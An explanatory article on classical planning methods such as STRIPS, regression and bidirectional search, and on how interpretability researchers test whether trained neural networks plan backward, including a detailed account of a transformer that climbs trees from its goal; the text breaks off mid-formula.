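# Why classical planning templates can mislead readers of learned planners

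## Classical planners and trained networks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. In its oldest programs, the classical planners, a programmer explicitly describes what each action requires and what it changes, and a hand-written search procedure adds actions to a sequence until the goal is met. Some procedures search forward from the present situation, and others search backward from the goal.

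Neural networks also solve problems that seem to call for planning, such as chess, box-pushing puzzles and rhymed verse, but nobody writes the procedure they follow. Training produces it as a very large collection of numbers, and researchers have to work out from those numbers what the network computes. Some report that a network "plans backward" from its goal, a phrase borrowed from classical planning that can mean several different things. Judging any such claim requires some knowledge of what a classical planner does when it works backward and what a network has in place of the planner's mechanisms.

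### Actions as lists of facts

The usual way to describe an action comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for a robot that moved around and pushed objects. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gave each action a name, a precondition that must hold before the action can happen, an add list of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that stop being true. For pushing an object from x to y, the precondition is that the object and the robot are both at x. The delete list removes those two facts, and the add list puts the object and the robot at y.

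Everything the lists leave out stays as it was. This convention removed a problem with an earlier system, which treated planning as pure theorem proving. That system needed special axioms stating that boxes stay put while the robot moves around, and after every move it might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place.

STRIPS described the world in logical formulas. Many later treatments use plain sets of facts instead, as the examples here will. A state is the set of all facts that hold at some moment. A goal is a smaller set of facts, and any state that contains all of them satisfies the goal, so one goal usually fits many states.

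### Progression and regression

Progression is planning forward, by applying actions to the current state and examining the results. An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains all of pre(a), the action's preconditions. Applying it gives the new state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the two lists. The planner tests whether s′ satisfies the goal and, if it does not, tries further actions from there.

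Regression is planning backward, by replacing a goal with the conditions that must hold before a chosen action can achieve it. An action is relevant to a goal set g if it adds at least one fact in g and deletes none of them. The new goal set, in the form that the textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* gives, is

g′ = (g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The planner works backward from the goal g by removing whatever the action will supply and adding whatever the action needs. Weld, in lecture slides on planning, calls the result the weakest precondition, the least that must be true before the action for g to be certain afterwards.

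The blocks world is a standard toy problem, small enough to work through by hand. Three blocks, red, green and blue, stand side by side on a table. The only kind of action is to lift a block x off the table and set it on a block y. Its preconditions are that x is on the table and that x and y are both clear, meaning nothing sits on them. The action adds "x on y" and deletes "x on the table" and "y clear". The goal has two facts, red on green and green on blue.

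Take "put red on green" as the last action of the plan. It adds one of the two goal facts, and it deletes "red on the table" and "green clear", neither of which is in the goal, so it is relevant. Striking out "red on green" leaves "green on blue", and the preconditions come in beside it. The new goal set is

{green on blue, red on the table, red clear, green clear}

Three of these four facts hold at the start. A second regression, through "put green on blue", replaces the fourth with conditions that also hold at the start, so the search can stop. The planner found the last action first, so the plan is to put green on blue, then red on green.

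"Put green on blue" was another candidate for the last action. It also adds a goal fact and deletes none, but regressing through it gives a goal set that contains both "red on green" and "green clear", which no arrangement of blocks satisfies. The formula only moves symbols between sets, so it doesn't detect the contradiction, and a planner without some extra check will keep searching for a way to reach that impossible state. Poole and Mackworth (2023) build such a check into their definition in *Regression Planning*, a section of their textbook, by treating a subgoal as an assignment of values to features of the world. In their example, a robot should end up in the office with coffee. Picking up the coffee cannot be its last action, because the robot has to be at the coffee shop to do it and cannot be in two places at once.

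Forward and backward search are asymmetric. Helmert, in *AI Planning*, points out that forward search starts from a single state while backward search starts from a set of states. In the blocks example, six actions are applicable at the start (each of three blocks could go on either of the others), but only two are relevant to the goal. However, a forward planner always has a complete state, which makes it easier to estimate the distance to the goal. Ruml, in a lecture comparing the two, says that forward search wastes effort on states irrelevant to the goal, and backward search on states unreachable from the start.

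Forward and backward searches can also loop forever. *State-Space Planning* gives examples of a forward search that moves a robot back and forth between the same two places and a backward search that alternates between loading and unloading the same container. To avoid such loops, a backward search can record the goal sets along its current path. If the current goal set contains an earlier one, the planner should backtrack because its task has become no easier.

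### A nine-node graph

Much of what follows uses one small example, a graph with nine nodes and eight one-way edges. S is the start and G is the goal.

```
S → A → B → C → G
S → D → E → F
H → C
```

Each node is a state and each arrow is an action. In STRIPS terms, the arrow from C to G has the precondition "at C", adds "at G" and deletes "at C", so regressing the goal "at G" through it gives the goal "at C". Goal sets here never contain more than one fact, so regression means following the arrows backward.

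The frontier of a search is the explicit list of states or goals that it has generated but not yet expanded. Expanding a state or goal means generating its neighbours. Breadth-first search always expands the oldest entry in the frontier first, so it covers the graph in layers.

| Steps taken | Forward from S | Backward from G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | G |
| 1 | A, D | C |
| 2 | B, E | B, H |
| 3 | C, F | A |
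| 4 | G | S |

Forward search has to choose between branches at S, and the branch through D reaches a dead end at F. Backward search has to choose between predecessors at C, and one of them, H, has no predecessor of its own. Without H, every node on the way back from G would have exactly one predecessor, and a program could follow the arrows in reverse without searching. The two dead ends also show Ruml's two kinds of waste. D, E and F can be reached from S but don't lead to G, while H leads to G but can't be reached from S.

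When forward search reaches G, it has established that a path exists but has not yet reconstructed it. To do so, the program needs a record of each node's parent, the node that produced it. G's parent is C, C's is B, and so on to S. The program follows these parents from G back to S, then reverses the resulting list. So even a purely forward search ends with a pass through G, C, B, A, S, and an observer who saw only this stage could easily mistake it for backward planning. Backward search records successors instead, so it can read off the path in the order of travel.

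### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957, works differently. It uses means-ends analysis, choosing an action because it reduces a difference between the current state and the goal. It makes the action's unmet preconditions into subgoals, which are intermediate conditions or states to reach on the way to the goal. GPS then treats each subgoal the same way, looking for a difference and an action to reduce it. Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963) describes the program as always working on one specific goal in a hierarchy of goals. Depending on how the attempt turns out, the program moves up to the goal above or down to a newly created subgoal. GPS therefore has to store the hierarchy and its current place in it.

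STRIPS adopted the method. Each node of its search tree pairs a model of the world with a list of goals, starting with the precondition of the most recently chosen action and ending with the main goal. In an example from Nilsson and Fikes, the robot starts at place a, box 1 at b and box 2 at c, and the goal is to have box 1 at k and box 2 anywhere but c. Pushing box 2 would help, but the robot must be at c to do it, so being at c becomes a subgoal. The robot can go there immediately, so the program applies that move to its model of the world and removes the subgoal. It then applies the push, leaving box 2's destination open for now. To push box 1 to k, the robot must be at b, so the program chooses b as the place to which the robot has just pushed box 2. The finished plan is to go to c, push box 2 to b, and push box 1 to k.

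STRIPS uses the goal to choose actions, but it updates its model of the world forward from the start state, one applied action at a time. Regression instead changes sets of goals and checks the start state only to see whether it can stop. Nilsson and Fikes claimed that their strategy combined many of the advantages of forward and backward search. *State-Space Planning* explains that STRIPS works only on the preconditions of the action it chose last, and once those hold, it commits to that action and does not backtrack. Both restrictions greatly reduce the search, but each can make STRIPS miss solutions. It cannot find a plan even for a problem as simple as swapping the values of two variables.

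### Bidirectional search

Bidirectional search goes forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Pohl (1969), in *Bi-Directional and Heuristic Search in Path Problems*, credited earlier versions to George Dantzig and to Nicholson, and proved a general form of the method correct. He pictured it as a red amoeba at the start and a blue one at the goal, each splitting at every junction to send offspring down every available edge.

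The algorithm searches from both the start and the goal. On each side, it keeps a set of nodes whose shortest distance is settled and a frontier of nodes one edge further out. For each node, it stores the best distance so far and the neighbour that gave that distance, which is a predecessor on the start's side and a successor on the goal's side. Each round, a rule determines which side to extend. Pohl showed that any rule gives a correct answer, and argued for extending the side with the smaller frontier.

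On the nine-node graph, the two searches meet at B after two steps each. The forward search has reached B and E, and the backward search has reached B and H. The forward record gives the path from S through A to B, and the backward record gives the rest, from B through C to G. Searching from both ends saves no work here, because the two searches together touch eight nodes, as many as forward search alone and two more than backward search alone. It saves work on larger problems. If every node had ten neighbours in each direction and the goal lay six steps away, a one-way search could have a million nodes in its last layer, while two searches of three steps would have about a thousand each.

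The searches have to meet, and whether they do depends on how they proceed. *Bidirectional Search*, a section from the first edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, warns that two depth-first searches, which each follow a single path as far as it goes, are likely to miss each other. It is also easy to stop too early. Pohl found that early proposals wrongly assumed that the first node both searches settle lies on the shortest path. Suppose one route goes through a node X, at distance 5 from either end, and another goes through P and then Q in three edges of length 3. Both searches settle X at distance 5, before the forward search settles Q or the backward search settles P, each at distance 6. X is the first node they share, but the path through it has length 10, while the shortest has length 9. Pohl's stopping test therefore also compares nodes that one search has settled and the other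 still has on its frontier, so it finds the shorter path through P, which is 3 from the start and 6 from the goal.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The input enters as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies these vectors by matrices of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. None of these steps is defined in terms of states, goals or search.

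A forward pass is one run through a network's fixed number of layers, from input to output. The name can be misleading here because "forward" refers to the order of the layers, not the direction of planning. A network could work backward from G to C during a forward pass.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or in the graph example the names of nodes) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so earlier contents can survive alongside later ones.

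Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. From its residual stream each position j computes a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, and position i computes a query vector q_i. Position i then receives the weighted sum

Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. The closer the match between query and key, the larger the weight. Given a list of the edges of the nine-node graph, a trained network might use attention to match the goal G with the edge that ends in G and bring back the name C. It might just as well match S with the edges that leave S, or do both in the same layer, because every position carries out its attention at the same time and each layer usually has several attention operations (heads) side by side. In the usual language model a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.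 Such a model writes one token per forward pass, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its next input.

Networks for board games and grid puzzles often use convolution. They hold a vector for every square, and each layer recomputes that vector from the vectors of nearby squares, typically the three-by-three patch centered on it, using the same weights for every square. With a patch that size, any information, such as the position of a wall or an estimate of how good a square is, travels one square per layer.

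A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries some of its activations, the hidden state, from one round to the next. Running more rounds adds computation without adding weights. Some agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, combine recurrence with convolution.

### Probes and causal interventions

A programmer can print a classical planner's frontier, but a network's activations are unlabeled, so researchers mostly rely on two tools to read them.

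A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a transformer has learned to take in graphs like the nine-node one and output the first move from S. A researcher runs it on several thousand graphs, saves one layer's activations, and fits a probe, often a linear function, to predict from them whether a given node lies on the path to the goal. High accuracy on graphs the probe was not trained on shows that the layer contains this information, but not that the network uses it. The information may be a by-product that no later layer uses, or it may follow so directly from the input that a probe would find it almost anywhere in the network.

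To learn what information a network uses, researchers turn to causal intervention, which means changing an activation or connection inside the network and observing the effect on its output. They may set an activation to zero, add a vector to it, or replace it with its counterpart from another run. As an example of replacement, suppose a second graph has an edge from F to G instead of the original edge from C to G, so that the right first move is D rather than A. The researcher runs the network on both graphs, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and checks the answer. If it switches from A to D, that activation carries something that the choice of move depends on. This could be the subgoal F, the choice of D itself, or only the fact that F now leads to G, and distinguishing these possibilities takes further interventions at other layers and positions.

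A classical planner and a network that solve the same problem can thus differ in nearly every working part.

| In a classical planner | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| State or goal as a set of named facts | Vectors of activations without labels |
| Actions with preconditions, add list and delete list | Weights, which may or may not encode such rules |
| Frontier of nodes still to expand | No separate list; activations at many positions change in parallel |
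| Record of parents or successors | No dedicated store; any such record has to sit in the activations |
| Current subgoal | Possibly a pattern in some activation, which a probe may find |
| Stopping test | A fixed number of layers, or a number of rounds or written tokens |
| Search at run time | Some mixture of computation at run time and results learned in training |

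## What it means to say that a network plans backward

A classical planner and a network can follow the same procedure even if they share no parts, just as one program can run on two very different computers. So a network could plan backward even though it is built differently from a classical planner. To find out whether one does, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same procedure and which of several meanings of "backward" to use.

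### Function and algorithm

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which any system that processes information can be studied. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes them as the system's function (the computational level), the series of computations that achieves this function (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm (the implementation level).

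On the nine-node graph, forward, backward and bidirectional search all return the path S, A, B, C, G. These different algorithms compute the same function, as would a table listing the right path for every possible graph. A network's correct answers therefore cannot show that it plans backward by regression.

Getting from the function to the algorithm takes interpretation. Every network has a trivial explanation, a trace of its whole computation on a given input, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the straightforward explanation. The trace formally proves that this input yields this output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some reading of what the activations represent, a researcher can only name the vectors as the representations and the forward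 pass as the algorithm. Saying that a network regresses is therefore a claim about what particular activations represent, for example that one pattern represents the subgoal "at C".

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The number of layers is part of the implementation, but it limits how many sequential steps any algorithm in the network can take.

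### Four claims under one name

Researchers who call a network's planning "backward" may be making any of four claims.

1. Goal-first readability: a probe can recover the part of the plan near the goal earlier in the computation than the part near the start.
2. Flow from the goal: information moves from the representation of the goal to the representations of earlier steps.
3. Regression: the network derives subgoals by inverting a model of its actions, chooses among alternatives, and acts on the choice.
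4. Conditioning on a later output: earlier outputs depend on a later output that the network already represents.

Only regression matches the classical meaning. Each of the other claims can be true of a network that does not regress.

Evidence for goal-first readability comes from probes at successive layers, or at successive rounds of a recurrent network, with a control to show that the probes don't work out the plan from the input themselves. But the order in which steps become readable may only reflect how easy they are to find. Only one edge of the nine-node graph leads into G, so C can be read directly from the edge list. Finding A takes longer because two edges leave S, and A is the right choice only if the path from it continues to G. A network that worked out the easy parts of a path first would show C before A, whichever way it searched. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna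 and Ameisen, 2026) gives an even simpler case, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, ran into this ambiguity with small transformers that they had trained to write four-node paths between a fixed start and a fixed goal. They compressed two sets of activations into short codes. Code X summarized what the model computed before it wrote the path, and code Y summarized the final state from which it wrote a given node. They then estimated the mutual information between the codes,

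I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. The early computation shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared this to working backward from the goal, as a person might. They also suggested that the edge list leaves less uncertainty about the later node, which could produce the same result by itself. Nor can the measure reveal which node the model found first, because code X lumps together all the layers before the last.

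To show that information flows from the goal, a researcher has to change the goal's representation and see whether the representations of earlier steps change in later layers. Trees give the plainest example of this flow without regression search. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found attention heads that start at a goal leaf and climb toward the root, one level per layer, which they call backward chaining. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the climb never involves a choice and isn't regression search.

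The goal can also influence every move without producing any subgoals. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs with two-way edges and up to ten nodes. The first layer gave each edge a vector. In the second layer, some attention heads looked up the edges at the current node, and others looked up the edges at the goal. In one of the models, distances between the edge vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances from spectral decomposition, a standard technique that places well-connected parts of a graph close together.

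From this, Cohen and colleagues inferred that the network follows a simple procedure. At each node, it takes the edge whose vector is closest to that of any edge at the goal. If the arrows of the nine-node graph ran both ways, the edge between S and A would be closer than the edge between S and D to the edge between C and G, so the procedure would choose A as the first step without working out C or B.

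The procedure scored 99.32% on the test graphs when run as an ordinary program, and the network scored 99.42%. The similar scores are only weak evidence that the network uses this procedure, since any good method would score about as well. But the procedure needs vectors with room for every edge, up to 45 in all. This led to the correct prediction that a network with vectors of 32 numbers would fail to learn the task and one with vectors of 64 would succeed.

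In work on language models, backward planning usually means conditioning on a later output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase this way for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly. Evidence for backward planning must show that suppressing the representation of the later word changes both that word and something the model writes before it.

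Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why the second part matters. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would probably still write "is", so the earlier word does not depend on the later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar standard, requiring a change in at least one intermediate token. Probing alone cannot meet this standard. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui used probes to read a coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three model families they tested, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

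A model can choose its next word based on a later word without performing regression. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the model Qwen-3 14B activates features (patterns that stand for a concept) for "accountant", and Hanna and Ameisen found that these features cause it to write "an" rather than "a". A learned association between each noun and its article would be enough to produce this behavior, with no model of actions and no alternatives to weigh. One could still describe the behavior in STRIPS terms by saying that writing "accountant" has the precondition that the previous word is "an", and that the model has regressed its goal by one step. The evidence for regression would be stronger if a model found several phrasings that could lead up to "accountant" and picked one that it could reach from the words already written.

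The claim that a network uses regression needs evidence for each part of the definition. The network's subgoals have to follow from the available actions, so if a researcher replaces the edge from C to G with one from F to G, the subgoal should change from C to F. The network also has to represent alternatives, such as B and H, the two ways into C, and choose between them. Finally, its moves have to depend on that choice. Suppose the graph has an extra edge from S to H, so that tracing back from either B or H reaches S. If the network has chosen H, overwriting that subgoal with B should switch its first move from H to A.

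Some of this evidence is easier to obtain than the rest. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used graphs with two correct paths and one decoy. In their standard models, the early computation shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. For six-node paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The activations therefore contain information about unused alternatives, but a model could encode which nodes connect to the goal without comparing paths.

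### The template argument

A researcher who recognizes a classical algorithm, such as regression planning, in a network's activations is using that algorithm as a template.

1. Regression leaves a certain trace, such as subgoals that appear first near the goal and later near the start.
2. The network shows this trace.
3. So the network performs regression.

The conclusion follows only if no other plausible computation leaves the same trace. Reports of backward planning seldom state this premise, and it is often the hardest one to defend. It matters, for instance, to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which compares a Sokoban agent's planning with bidirectional search partly because the agent's decoded plans grow from both ends.

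The premise fails on the nine-node graph. Suppose the trace is that a probe can detect that C lies on the path to the goal, G, before it can detect that A does. Regression from G would produce this order, but so would a forward search that marks the path only in its final pass back from G.

A network that merges paths would also seem to plan backward from the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes that a transformer can search from all nodes at once, keeping a set of reachable nodes at each node and merging these sets layer by layer. Suppose the path is S → A → B → C → G, and the sets cover one step after the first layer, two after the second, and four after the third. C's set contains G after the first layer, B's after the second, and A's and S's after the third. A probe for whether a node leads to the goal would therefore succeed first at C, then at B, then at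 A and S, even though each node has been collecting the nodes ahead of it and the network hasn't searched backward from G.

Bayes' rule gives the value of such a trace as evidence:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace | regression) / P(trace | no regression)

If a network that plans by regression always shows the trace, and a network that does something else shows it half the time, then finding the trace only doubles the odds that a network plans by regression. A useful experiment tests for an effect that the rival computations would rarely produce. Causal interventions are usually better than probes at ruling out those rivals, although formal results show that several explanations can still fit what an intervention finds.

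The first premise can also fail. A network might regress but store its subgoals in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so the probe's failure to find them does not rule out regression.

### Templates as hypotheses

Templates can still help researchers identify a mechanism and find its limits, because they provide something to test and can yield predictions precise enough to fail. From the idea of backward chaining, Brinkmann and colleagues predicted that the output of the attention head in layer ℓ encodes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. To test this, they replaced that output with the head's output on a different tree that had the same node in that position. On paths short enough for backward chaining to reach the root, the network performed nearly as well as before. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers did not match the prediction.

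Research on modular addition, the task of finding the remainder when a + b is divided by n, has produced less consistent explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes how they changed. An early analysis found that a transformer places numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. Other researchers then found networks that instead average the two points on the circle, a mechanism they called the pizza, and networks that contain both mechanisms. One group tried to extend the clock account to permutations, the reorderings of a list, but a later group found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

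McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

If they are right, a familiar template does fit, but only when the description is abstract enough to ignore the differences that led earlier researchers to see separate algorithms. The same could easily happen with backward planning. Regression, path merging and the nearest-edge procedure all count as one algorithm if the description says only that the goal is used to pick the first step. The claim that a network regresses is informative only if the description is detailed enough to distinguish the three.

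### Search that resembles no known algorithm

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have debated in online forums whether it makes sense to look for a search process inside networks at all. One practical reason to look is that anyone who found this process might be able to read the network's goal, or even replace it.

Some researchers argue that learned search may not resemble any known algorithm. Textbook methods tend to generate candidate solutions, score them and refine them, but people often search differently. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, and someone planning a long trip may start with requirements that hardly depend on the destination, such as booking a flight. A network might likewise use compressed concepts or constraints that don't correspond to any particular state or action, and a probe for candidate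 moves would miss them.

The design of transformers is another reason to expect unfamiliar methods. Most classical searches repeat the same routine, such as evaluating a state, many times. Transformers are less likely to learn such algorithms because they have a limited number of sequential steps and because each layer has its own weights, so training would have to produce the routine separately in every layer that uses it.

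The shortest-path networks that Cohen and colleagues studied partly support this argument. They found no evidence that the networks use traditional dynamic programming, which builds up shortest paths from the solutions of smaller problems, and they believe the nearest-edge procedure is new. But they found the procedure by asking whether graph theory already had a way to turn edges into vectors, so they did use a template, though from mathematics rather than planning.

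A more sceptical contributor doubts that looking for search inside networks is worth pursuing in its usual form. A definition that covers every kind of search (start with some options, use them to generate others, and stop with a single action) is too broad to guide anyone looking inside a network, but a narrower one may leave out what the network does. Participants in a related exchange could not agree on whether Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves equations directly without trying any candidates, counts as search. A network with a fixed number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search, and it may have to use a series of heuristics to do so, which makes the boundary between search and heuristics hard to draw in practice. Even confirming that a network searches might not reveal its goal, since many procedures that qualify as search have no consistent objective.

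The sceptic instead looks for smaller operations, such as generating, evaluating, comparing, eliminating or merging options. These can also be hard to tell apart, because merging two options can have the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other.

Regression is easier to define than search in general, and it is specific enough to test. But a network that fails the test may still be searching in a way that nobody has described, so it is also useful to test for smaller operations. On the nine-node graph, a researcher can check whether the network ever represents both B and H as ways into C, and whether a later layer removes H, without first deciding whether to call the whole process search.

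## A transformer that climbs a tree from its goal

The clearest published case of a network working backward from its goal is a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in trees, where no node has more than one incoming edge. They worked out what most of its parts do. They had first trained networks that succeeded on general directed graphs, but had trouble interpreting them.

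### The task and the network

Each problem is a random binary tree with 16 nodes, and the goal is one of its leaves. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, then the goal, then the root, and the network has to write the path from the root down to the goal, one node per forward pass. A tree contains only one such path, so the training answers are the same whatever search method produced them, and the network cannot have copied its direction of search from the data.

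Without H and its edge, the nine-node graph is a smaller tree of this kind, with root S and leaves G and F. Before the network writes its first node, it has to determine that G, which is three edges below A, lies under A rather than D.

The transformer has six layers, with one attention head in each, and 1.2 million weights. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees, shuffling the edges of each. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees outside the training set. The training set covers such a small fraction of the possible trees that memorization cannot explain this accuracy.

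### One edge per layer

The first layer gathers the information needed for the climb. Each edge is two tokens, the parent and then the child, and the attention head copies the parent's name into the child's position. For the edge C → G, the position of G then holds both node names. The same head also copies the goal into the position from which the network will write its next node.

Linear probes confirm both steps. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the probes by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. A probe for the whole edge at the child's position scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the parent comes first and a position cannot use information from later tokens. A probe for the goal at the writing position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

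From the second layer on, the heads can act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge whose child is the node most recently fetched, and copies that edge's parent to the writing position. On the small tree, the climb goes like this:

| Layer | Edge matched | Node copied to the writing position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | G, the goal |
| 2 | C → G | C |
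| 3 | B → C | B |
| 4 | A → B | A |
| 5 | S → A | S |

The climb has reached the root, so the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head, and the network outputs A. At the next position, it copies in the goal and climbs again. Because the first layer only prepares the climb, a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, so this six-layer network can climb at most five.

The main causal evidence is the swap test described earlier, which replaces a head's output with its output on another tree that has the same node at that point in the climb. Brinkmann and colleagues scored these swaps, a method known as causal scrubbing, by how much of the network's performance survives:

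recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The three losses are those of the network with swapped activations, a model that rates all tokens equally likely, and the intact network. A score of 100% means the swap does not raise the loss, and a negative score means the network with swapped activations does worse than guessing uniformly. On paths of up to five edges, the score is close to 100%. This is a demanding test because the two trees can differ in everything except the shared node. If a head also carried the network's choice of first step, for instance, many of the swaps would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

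*Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier hackathon project by some of the same researchers, tested the role of the goal more directly. The team ran a six-layer tree network on the same tree with two different goals and copied activations from one run to the other. Copying them at the goal's position before the first layer strongly affected the choice of branch, but copying them there after that layer had almost no effect. Copying them at the position where the network writes its output had a very large effect. Both results fit a network that copies the goal once and does the rest of its computation at the output position.

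### Paths of more than five edges

In a 16-node tree the goal can lie much further down. One of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues print has root 9 and goal 11, and consists of two long branches:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

Five steps up from 11 lead only to 15, which leaves open whether the path starts with 1 or 7.

The network gets further because other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, climb at the same time. They include commas, which carry no useful information, and tokens whose information the network has already copied elsewhere. Each register copies in some node, and the same deduction heads climb from it. In the last layers, the writing position collects these stretches of path and joins any that overlap with its own. In the tree above, the climb from 11 has reached 6 after layer 4. If one register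 held the stretch from 6 up to 13, and another the stretch from 13 up to 9, joining all three would show that 1 is the right first step.

A linear probe recovered the stretches from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. Brinkmann and colleagues derived the probe's labels from the attention patterns, by noting which positions each register drew on, so the probe shows only that the registers hold what they appear to collect. To test whether the network uses these stretches, the researchers replaced the registers' activations with those from other trees. This did not affect performance on paths of up to four edges and barely affected it on paths of five, but substantially reduced it on longer paths. The network thus relies on the registers when a path is too long for the climb from the goal to cover, although Brinkmann and colleagues found that other factors also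 contribute to its choices there.

They describe the node where a register starts as a subgoal, but it is not one in the classical sense, because regression and means-ends analysis derive subgoals from the goal. The prompt gives the edges before the goal, so a register in the edge list starts climbing before the goal has appeared. Training largely fixes its starting point. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 usually started from node 6, wherever node 6 was in the tree. Registers switched to a different node mainly when their usual one was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. The resulting stretch may lie on a branch unrelated to the goal, in which case it does not help.

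The last two layers also contain a forward-looking fallback, which favors a next step that is not an immediate dead end. Their heads attend to the child's position in every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers its child's score as the next output and raises its parent's. For most nodes the two effects roughly cancel, but a leaf is never a parent, so its score can only fall. The current node's children are not lowered, because the heads skip the edges that lead to them, and those with children of their own gain.

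Probes for the current node's children scored 0 out of 100 after layer 4, about 48 after layer 5 and 98 after layer 6, so the model computes the fallback in its later layers. The fallback works well on long paths because they leave few nodes for side branches, so wrong turns are often leaves. It would not help at the root of the tree above, where 1 and 7 both have children. Because it examines the nodes one step ahead of the current one, it resembles progression more than any kind of backward planning.

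Registers and the fallback explain why swapping the outputs of the last two heads led to confident mistakes on longer paths. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the test without swapping what those two heads drew from the registers and the children's positions, the network recovered most of its performance at all path lengths. The full account therefore covers most of what the network does, but climbing from the goal is only one part of that account.

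### The order of the edges

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analyzed it only on lists in backward order, which start with the edges near the leaves and end with those at the root. Preliminary checks suggested that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, though which positions serve as registers varies somewhat.

The variation matters for the claim that the network climbs from its goal, because when the list starts at the root instead, all 15 child positions act as registers and the network climbs from every one of them. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar in their tree network. With the edges 8 → 7, 7 → 14 and 14 → 10, the position of 10 first drew on the position of 14 and, a layer later, on that of 7. If the network reads the small tree from S downward, the position of G in the edge list could gather C, B and A before G appears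 as the goal in the prompt. The network would then use the goal only to select which finished chain to look up.

Climbing from every node resembles the path merging that *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* proposes, in which merging happens at all nodes at once and could in theory run in either direction. Reordering the edges seems to change how much of the computation starts from the goal, even though the problem stays the same.

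### Climbing without choosing

The climb isn't regression search, because each node has only one parent to move to. The network needs no frontier, since there is never more than one node to explore next. It also never has to satisfy several conditions together.

One could still call the climb regression, in the limiting case where every goal has only one relevant action. The network does derive each node from the edges in the prompt, and its first step depends on the result. But in this case regression is indistinguishable from following pointers, so the experiments cannot show whether the network could choose between two edges leading into the same node.

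A mathematical result about the same task shows where a choice would have to enter. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a transformer with a single layer can learn to trace a path from goal to root if it writes down every step. Gradient descent is the standard training method. At each step, the part of the output that names the next node is

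Σ_j w_j p_j, where w_j = exp(c_jᵀ W n) / Σ_m exp(c_mᵀ W n)

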